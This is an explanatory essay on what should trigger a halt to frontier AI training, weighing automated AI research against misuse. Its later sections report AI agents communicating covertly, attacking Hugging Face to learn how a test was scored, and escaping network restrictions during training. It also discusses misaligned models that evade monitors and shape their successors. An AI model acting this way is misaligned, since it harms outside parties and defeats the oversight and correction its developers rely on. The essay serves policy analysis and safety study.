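# Why automated AI research differs from misuse as a reason to halt frontier AI training

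## Conditional training halts and what can set them off

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023, researchers have drawn up plans for stopping this work if it becomes too dangerous, and some of the companies have recently asked for such plans. A training halt is an agreed or imposed stop to the training of new frontier models, either for a set time or until stated conditions hold. A conditional halt begins only when an observable condition, called the trigger, occurs, and everyone under the rule must then stop.

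Most of the triggers in these plans are capabilities that a person could use to cause harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The worry is mostly about the people who get hold of the model. In automated AI research, AI systems do the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems, and people do less and less of it. Here the worry is about the developer, whose own staff use the model to build the next one. This difference may matter a good deal for what should trigger a halt, because different people can use a model at different points in its life.

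### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a new model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so policies on access to computing power affect this stage most. Access to the model is limited at this point to the engineers who run the training and, if the developer rents its chips, the company that supplies them.

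The second stage, called post-training, is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the model does what they want. More people have access at this stage, including workers who label data and sometimes invited outside testers.

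Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent AI gains to it and to the extra computing power that models use while answering. A halt that stopped only pretraining would therefore allow much of AI progress to continue.

The next stage is internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for work exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Employees often get versions that customers never see, such as "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer's copy can do. Some employees can rewrite its standing instructions or let it direct other AI systems. Outsiders see almost none of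 this because internal use produces no user reports, press reviews or market entry for a regulator to notice.

External release is the last stage. Most customers reach a model through an app or a programming interface, where the developer can log and filter their use or cut off their access. Some developers publish the model's parameters instead, and then anyone can download a copy that the developer cannot take back.

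In practice the stages overlap. A company can use a model internally while still training it, and can keep adjusting it for months without declaring a finished version. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expects that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release because what a company does with its private models today determines which models the public gets later, and how soon.

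### The parts of a conditional halt

Anyone who drafts a conditional halt has to settle five things. The first is the trigger, which must be observable and preferably measurable. The second is the activity that stops, which could be pretraining above a certain size, all training, the use of models for research, or release. The choice matters a lot because a developer could keep using its model in private under a ban on release, while a ban on pretraining would leave all existing models in use.

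The drafters must also say whether the halt applies to the company that reached the trigger, its domestic rivals, or every frontier developer in the world. They must say who will check that those developers have stopped, and whether the halt ends on a set date, when the model passes a test, or when a named body decides. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives a shorter version of this list, in which a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A proposal that omits any of these may still be useful as a statement of concern, but nobody could carry it out.

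### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the fullest early attempt to work out the details of a conditional halt. It proposes a five-step scheme for what frontier developers should do if a test shows that one of their models has a dangerous capability. Others had already called for a general moratorium on frontier development, but under this scheme work continues until a model fails a test.

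1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. There was some precedent for this: OpenAI had given an outside team, ARC Evals, access to GPT-4 before its release.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses. It stops current training runs of that model and of similar ones, delays planned runs, releases none of them, restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back publication of related research.
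3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the developer itself, from a public notice or through a third party. They pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sit higher than the threshold that set off the pause.

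The scheme thus stops much more than training. It also does not specify the danger threshold, which is the hardest number to set. Alaga and Schuett argue only that the threshold should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, and that it must not let a dangerous model through. Nor do they say how alike two models must be to count as similar, which determines how many companies would have to pause after a single failed test. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that result depends largely on what the experts took "sufficiently" to mean.

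They then work out four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
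| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because money and prestige give companies reasons not to comply, and a single company that stays out could cause severe harm. A contract is firmer, though a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. They considered the mutual auditor close to the best mix of desirable and achievable, with a legal requirement as the eventual goal. However, laws take time to pass, and the companies may lobby to weaken them.

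Competition law is a serious obstacle to the versions that rest on private agreement. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may breach Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty or the Sherman Act in the United States, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. This is one reason for passing notices through an auditor or a regulator. Developers could also game the scheme by training their models to pass the tests, and a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause, or even try to cause one, to catch up. The paper proposing the scheme acknowledges that nobody has empirical evidence for its benefits and that the case for them rests on plausibility alone.

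Two of their remarks matter especially for automated research. The first is that most risk scenarios require a model to reach the public, although a model could do damage earlier through internal use, a leak or theft. The second is that if a pause allowed work on small models only, researchers could spend the time on software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods that get more out of the same computing power. When large runs started again, all of those improvements would arrive at once and capabilities could jump. So a pause has to slow the research itself, which a limit on release would not do.

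### Two kinds of trigger

The capabilities Alaga and Schuett give as examples include manipulating people, finding weaknesses in software, designing biological weapons, seeking power and planning over long periods, but not automated AI research. They prescribe the same measures for every capability, and it is not obvious that these suit every case.

A misuse trigger is set at a capability that is dangerous because a person could use the model to do harm. Suppose an auditor asks thirty people without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous virus. With an ordinary search engine, none of them makes any progress. With a new model's help, twelve write plans that specialists judge workable. The agreed limit was three, so the trigger is met, but the model can harm people in this way only if someone with bad intentions gets access to it.

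In another invented case, the trigger is automated research. A developer has agreed to stop training new models if its AI systems ever carry more than half of its research projects from first idea to final result without correction by a person. The share is 10% in March and 55% in September, so the developer must stop, even though no customer has used these systems and nobody has tried to hurt anyone. The company has become much faster at building AI, and its staff understand less of how it makes progress.

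In 2026, developers began to talk publicly about the second kind. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that the trend in its own laboratory, taken far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. It said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, and that its models still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. Even so, it wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

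The following month employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories when The Next Web reported on it in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they were asking because companies may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They did not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

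About 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary employees think. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that by the end of November Anthropic had gone further on its own, delaying its next pretraining run and adopting a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

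If governments and companies build a way to halt training, they will have to decide what triggers it. The case for singling out automated research rests on three claims, and a reader could accept one and reject the next.

1. **Automated research does its harm inside the developer.** On this view the damage, or the step that makes it very hard to prevent, comes while only the company's staff and systems have the model. The contrast with misuse weakens if dangerous cyber or biological capabilities can also do serious harm before release.
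2. **A training halt therefore fits automated research better than it fits misuse.** If the danger comes from outside users, a developer can withhold the model or restrict what they do with it. Withholding it from customers does nothing to stop the company from building a successor, whereas a training halt does. The doubtful word is "therefore". During a halt the company could still set its existing models to work on better algorithms, in which case a limit on internal use might fit the danger more closely.
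3. **Acceleration makes delay costlier for this trigger than for others.** Inspectors need time to confirm that a company has crossed a line, and governments need time to act. If AI research is running at three times its earlier pace, a three-month inquiry lets through nine months of progress by the old measure. A model that can help to make a virus is dangerous for as long as the inquiry lasts, but that ability does not by itself bring the next model any closer.

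## How automated AI research can do harm before any release

The claim that automated research does its harm inside the developer rests on a chain of events that starts when a company begins using its new model internally. Companies have already taken the early steps. Most of the harm later in the chain is inferred, and the inferences range from well supported to close to guesswork.

### From one model to the next

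Internal use often begins weeks or months before release. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Some models stay internal for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

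The developer gives the new model research to do and the access that research requires. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work roughly into engineering, such as writing code for experiments and fixing bugs, and science, such as forming hypotheses and choosing which experiments get computing power. The report came out of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. At the time of the workshop, AI helped mostly with the engineering.

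Even for the engineering, an AI agent (a model equipped to carry out long tasks with little supervision) needs access to code and training runs that customers' copies lack. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research thought it plausible that advanced internal models would hold several such permissions at once, but in 2025 it had no public evidence of what companies allowed. By October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stated without qualification that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, in a paper for the research organisation RAND titled *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*.

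The model then helps to build the next one. Much of its output is ordinary code, but some directly affects what the new model learns. Developers use models to filter the new model's training data, create its practice tasks and grade its answers. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. He is unlikely to have checked each one as closely as if he had built it.

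*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo Research, describes how far this has gone. It defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of research work, the review of that work and decisions about it from people to AI agents. The transfer of work is far along. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. These figures come from the companies, which each choose what to measure.

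People check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those, which is roughly one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions went on to further review. These figures may understate how much people check, since they count safety review and presumably leave out what researchers read of their own agents' results. Still, a reviewer who sees only what another AI system has flagged depends on that system to notice the problem.

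The successor takes over the same role, and its developer has a growing reason to supervise it less. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for coding and experiments and two for human decisions and review. If agents cut the eight days to one, the project takes three days and people account for two thirds of the time, so reducing their part becomes the main way to save more. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a rival that waits less will move faster.

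AI has taken over less of the decision-making than of any other part of AI research. People still set the broad direction of research and approve large training runs and releases, and Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues see an early sign of change in Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it. Anthropic is therefore delegating a lot of work to Claude, but it is still some way from letting Claude decide what the company should build.

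### Why a test before release comes too late

A developer could go round this loop several times without releasing anything, so a safety test just before release would come after any harm done along the way. METR made the general argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, observing that company safety policies and outside evaluations, including its own, concentrated on testing models before public release. That approach makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, because the main risk is to the customer. METR thought powerful AI was closer to dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, which can hurt people other than the customer and need strong security long before anyone uses them.

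METR described three ways in which an unreleased model could harm the public. Thieves could steal the model and use it however they liked, and testing how it behaves with customers does little to prevent that. Employees could secretly misuse it, quite possibly before that testing takes place. Or an agent pursuing goals that nobody intended could sabotage research or escape the company's control, during internal use or even during training. METR added that stopping a model's use does not undo its creation. Even if a developer withdraws a model from customers and its own staff, somebody may steal the parameters as long as they exist.

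METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered tests before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

METR based this argument on analogy and on what models might soon be able to do, without actual cases. Some cases followed in 2026, when agents in training and testing attacked outside computer systems. But METR's argument covers more than automated research, which matters when comparing it with misuse. Theft and secret use by employees are forms of misuse that can happen before release, and they would be just as worrying with a model that knew a great deal about viruses but couldn't do AI research. Only the sabotage of research requires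 the developer to have given the model research to do.

### A misaligned model could shape its successor

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a model might give a customer bad advice. In a research role, it could influence the training of the next model, do poor safety research that looks sound, or distort the evaluations meant to reveal the next model's faults. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a misalignment cycle, in which each model passes its misalignment on to a more capable successor and the company, unaware of the problem, gives the successor the same role.

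Delaney and colleagues say a model needs means, motive and opportunity to do harm before release. It must be able to do harm without the monitors noticing, be inclined to do so, and have enough access and little enough supervision to act. They want developers to address all three in a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. They expect that arguments that a model lacks the means will be the first to fail, because capabilities keep growing. Arguments about access remain sound only if someone keeps trying to break the controls. In the long run, the safety case would depend mainly on motive, which is hard to measure because a model may behave well only while it is observed.

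There is already some evidence that misaligned models are hard to detect. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to tell production models apart from models trained to be misaligned. So a company could quite easily give research work to a misaligned model without knowing it.

There is much less evidence on whether that model could then corrupt its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the fullest account, a thought experiment about a model with the broad mission of improving AI research. The model earns trust through real successes and receives more resources. Reviews and rules then slow it down, and training rewards it each time it gets round them. Every step is plausible, but the outcome depends on all of them happening and developers noticing none.

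The danger may not require a full cycle, though. If a model merely did safety research badly and nobody noticed, an unsafe successor could take over its role without inheriting any goal from it.

### People could lose track of the research

Human understanding can fall behind even when nothing is wrong with the model. Agents produce more code and results than people can read, so people have to approve work they don't really understand or pass the review to more agents. Frontier companies have admitted this. Pistillo and colleagues quote a statement that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

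The difficulty grows as the delegated work becomes more abstract. A researcher who sets a question and lets an agent run the experiment can at least check whether the result answers it. Once the agent also chooses the questions, its supervisors may no longer know which goals the research serves, or why. In September 2026 a group that included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned that people who withdraw from research could lose the chance to spot problems and the know-how to fix them. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), their example was an attack by OpenAI's agents so extensive that the independent investigators needed AI to analyse it.

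Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the organisation around the model. They used public materials to construct a description of a generic AI company that uses coding agents, then applied three established safety engineering methods to it. They define loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Timing matters because a harmful change may already have spread when a monitor correctly alerts someone with full power to intervene. They also found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards, without any single failure that might prompt an investigation. Because the company is a reconstruction, the analysis shows where such an organisation could fail, but not how often real ones do.

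A company's poor understanding of its own research harms people only if something goes wrong that a well-informed person would have caught. The company may be lucky, but it would have no way of knowing that, and it could not make a convincing safety case to anyone else.

### Capabilities could arrive before anyone is ready

If research speeds up, a company may have a model with dangerous abilities before it has built safeguards for them, or before any government knows the model exists. Toner and colleagues mention cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks, along with slower effects on jobs and on people's relationships with AI. In this respect, the concern about automated research overlaps with the concern about misuse, because faster research brings the familiar dangers sooner and with less warning.

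The secrecy of automated AI research matters as much as its speed. Over the past decade, outsiders could follow AI progress fairly well from what companies released. They could also watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, but software progress needs neither. Apollo Research therefore said in 2025 that a burst of software progress inside one company might give outsiders no visible warning.

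A modest version of this has since occurred. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The change in pace is clear once the unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended withholding details of what drives the speed-up, partly because they could help other companies go faster.

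For an internal acceleration to have large effects outside the companies, research must also keep accelerating, and skill at AI research must carry over to other fields. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it self-evident that this skill would carry over. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data or slow trial and error in the physical world, since even the best experts often can't work out the result of an experiment without running it. If they are right, effects elsewhere will lag behind automation inside the companies, and governments could use that time to prepare.

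### A few people could command the research workforce

A perfectly obedient model might make this danger worse. Tom Davidson, of the nonprofit Forethought Research, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances. A company with a model as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Each improved model would extend the company's lead, and the company would have little reason to let competitors use it.

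Whoever controls those copies would need little help from other people. Abuses of power have usually required many people's cooperation, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to the press, which software that follows orders will not do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They begin to use it for their own ends, deliberately or by gradual drift, and in the worst case against an elected government.

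This is the most speculative of the dangers. It requires a lead too large for rivals or the state to close, abilities in persuasion, strategy and cyber operations as well as AI research, and a board, staff and regulators who notice too late. The growth of the workforce is easier to observe. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By August, Anthropic had 30,000 agents. An agent is not equal to a researcher, so the comparison makes the prediction look slightly more accurate than it was, but the staff of a single company still direct all of those agents.

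### Supervision, safety research and the dispute over speed

One might object that a model is safest while it is used only internally. A company knows who its employees are, can log what they do and can switch an agent off. A released model may have millions of users, some with bad intentions.

This objection is weaker because employees are not the model's only users. Agents now direct other agents, and at Anthropic only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a human reader, which is not close supervision. The objection still has some force. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control of the process, and a company that notices something is wrong can stop its own agents far more easily than it can recall a model whose parameters it has published.

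A harder objection to answer is that AI also speeds up safety research. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, from the Japanese trade press, describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude spent five days proposing ways to align AI systems, testing those ideas and evaluating the results. People set the research problem and the method of evaluation, and Claude designed the individual experiments. Google DeepMind expects AI eventually to do most of the intellectual work on safety. If safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, the balance between them need not get worse.

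Safeguards probably won't improve as fast as capabilities. The doubling that METR measured concerns well-specified tasks. Some safety work fits that description, but judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere fits it much less closely. A regulator's inquiry or a board's deliberation may not get faster at all. A company that relies on its models to check its models must also already have grounds to trust them. Even so, a rule that ended all internal use would give up some protection, because the same agents that can work on a more capable successor can also work on safeguards. At present, each company decides how to divide that work.

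Experts disagree about whether runaway progress will happen at all. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different expectations of how automation would unfold, four of which their report describes.

| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share, and eventually everything | Each gain speeds up the next | Almost nothing |
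| Fizzle | A growing share | Gains are too small to sustain themselves, and capabilities level off early | Less and less of the research |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities, such as coding and running experiments | It quickens until the remaining human steps hold it back | Stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Some activities, while new kinds of work keep appearing | It may be very fast | Stay central |

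Amdahl's law is the principle from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that have not sped up increasingly set the overall pace, as in the ten-day project above. Toner and colleagues use the law to explain why progress might stay manageable, and Pistillo and colleagues use it to explain why companies will want to remove people from the process. Both can be right, depending on whether AI can do the remaining human steps, or whether companies let it try before it can do them well.

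The participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and deserves preparation, but they differed widely on its likelihood and doubted that new data would settle the matter. For example, experts might attribute a model's struggles with a mouse and keyboard either to a basic limit or to poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. The Los Angeles Times article describes a similar disagreement between John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Thickstun points out that people have for years used each generation of models to help write the next, and that attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains, not big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks, based on Anthropic's rising figures, that such leaps are now much closer.

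METR's November findings changed some minds. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR's team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A doubling fits both the early stage of an explosion and an expanding pie equally well.

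Some of these dangers depend much more than others on whether automated research causes an explosion in AI progress. A misaligned agent could damage safety research even at today's pace, and people can lose track of research simply because there is too much of it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore hold that the risk of losing control exists even without an explosion, though an explosion would make it worse. If progress levels off early, governments are much less likely to be caught unprepared and a company is much less likely to gain a permanent lead, because governments would have time to act and rivals would have time to catch up.

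## How misuse does harm, and when the same capabilities do harm during training

Misuse usually starts with somebody outside the company, whereas automated research can go wrong with only the company's own staff and agents involved. Suppose a man wants to shut down a hospital's computers but doesn't know how. For a frontier model to help him do it, the model must have the necessary ability, and he must have access to it and intend to go ahead. He must also carry out any practical steps the model can't, and the attack must get past the hospital's defences.

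How much a person must do beyond using the model varies a lot between capabilities. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and even perfect instructions from a model provide none of these. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an agent can do much of the work itself. As agents improve, the person may contribute little beyond the request.

### Preventing misuse without stopping training

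A developer can weaken the ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though the model may infer some of what is missing. More often, the developer keeps the ability and limits what users can get from it by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, including some that the model should have refused.

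Refusals and classifiers are hard to apply to cybersecurity, because someone checking their own company's software for weaknesses asks much the same questions as an attacker. A model that refuses both leaves the defender without help. Vetted access avoids this problem by considering who the user is. ITPro describes OpenAI's plan for a trusted partner system that lets only known groups use its latest models for security work. OpenAI had already reported attempts by criminals to automate malware campaigns with its models, and it bans accounts that look suspicious.

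OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their strongest models in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Limits like these apply to customers, so the developer can keep training.

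If a user gets past the developer's safeguards, the developer can still close the account, switch off a feature or withdraw the model, because most customers use the model on the developer's servers. Other people can intervene in the later steps toward harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and software makers can fix weaknesses before a new model becomes widely available, which is a good reason to give defenders access first.

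None of these safeguards has to be very reliable, because their effects multiply. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack. Refusals stop 90% of them, classifiers stop 90% of the remaining 100, and nine of the last ten fail at the practical steps, so one attack succeeds. Without refusals or classifiers, 100 would succeed. These numbers are invented, and real safeguards are more likely to fail together, since a trick that defeats the refusals may also defeat the classifiers. The safeguards combine this way only if users have to access the model through its developer.

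### Where limits on access fail

A thief who copies a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, can run the model on his own machines. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or screen his requests with a classifier, and he can probably remove the model's refusals with some further training. METR adds that a thief might instead take the company's research secrets and use them to build his own model. Only better security helps against either kind of theft. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

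A developer that publishes its weights gives everybody this kind of access on purpose. It may have good reasons, since researchers can study the model and small companies can adapt it, but it can't take the copies back if somebody discovers a dangerous use a year later. Open weights also limit what other companies can achieve by restricting their own models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expected many outside models, including open ones, to match the hacking ability of its internal models soon. If that is right, restricting Astra's cyber features gives defenders a head start but won't keep the ability away from attackers permanently.

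Vetting customers also doesn't stop employees from secretly misusing a model, a risk METR warned about. To prevent that, the company has to restrict and record what its own staff do, and a senior enough employee may still be able to get around the rules.

The risk of theft is also why METR considers training much less reversible than internal use or release, since a company that stops a training run still has the weights. For example, OpenAI quarantined the weights of an internal model that led an attack on another company in July 2026, and it must keep guarding them unless it destroys every copy. METR advised companies to avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle.

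A training halt has some use against misuse. If a company can't keep a capable foreign government from stealing its next model, restricting customers would still leave much of the danger, which the company could remove by not training the model. Deleting the weights after training would work only if nobody had copied them, which the company could find hard to confirm. A halt doesn't remove the danger from models that already exist.

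### The July attack on Hugging Face

Theft, open release and insider misuse all involve a person who means to do harm. In July 2026, AI agents with strong cyber capabilities did harm that no person intended.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several models could break into software, so that it could decide which safeguards the models would need before release. It intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage.

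The attack began on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's security staff did not receive an alert until 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data.

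The warning signs began in May, when agents started leaving messages for each other during training. By the end of that month, one had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how much these signs mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

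The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most of them had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they got the answer.

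METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company selected, and relied on AI agents to read most of it. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the general course of events, which METR and OpenAI agree on.

This case followed the misuse route without a malicious user. OpenAI supplied the capability and the access, and the goal came from the test. Agents carried out every practical step, which was possible because the whole attack took place on computers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task and continued anyway, while others declined to take part. OpenAI called the result "dangerous actions that no human directed".

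OpenAI's safeguards for customers might well have prevented the harm from this test. OpenAI ran it with weaker protections than its released products have, and later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But a company has to test its model without those protections to learn what a thief could do with it. OpenAI ran the test to measure the danger from misuse, and the test itself caused a different harm.

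### Breaches by accident

Other companies had breaches too, though most were closer to accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, malicious software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

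In a similar case at Meta, a model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a mistake in the setup, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI learned of another case on 29 July from Irregular, a company that tests its models. Irregular had instructed the models to attack a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, and one of them attacked a real website whose name happened to match the target's.

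In the Irregular case, the model did what its instructions said, but to the wrong target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went well beyond their instructions. The difference matters little to the owner of a breached system, but a lot for prevention. A tester can avoid the first kind of failure by checking the connection and choosing a different name. The second kind could occur even in a carefully built test, because the agents look for weaknesses its builders missed.

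### The September escape

On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet, this time during training. Its task was to identify a person from details in a blog post, and it had only an offline copy of the web to search. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent first asked for the capital of France, apparently to check that the connection worked. After the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

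OpenAI reported no damage to anyone, so this was a much smaller event than the July attack. It is still important evidence because OpenAI had strengthened its research systems over the summer and written a safety case for this kind of work. The company admitted that "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since built a system that it says can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

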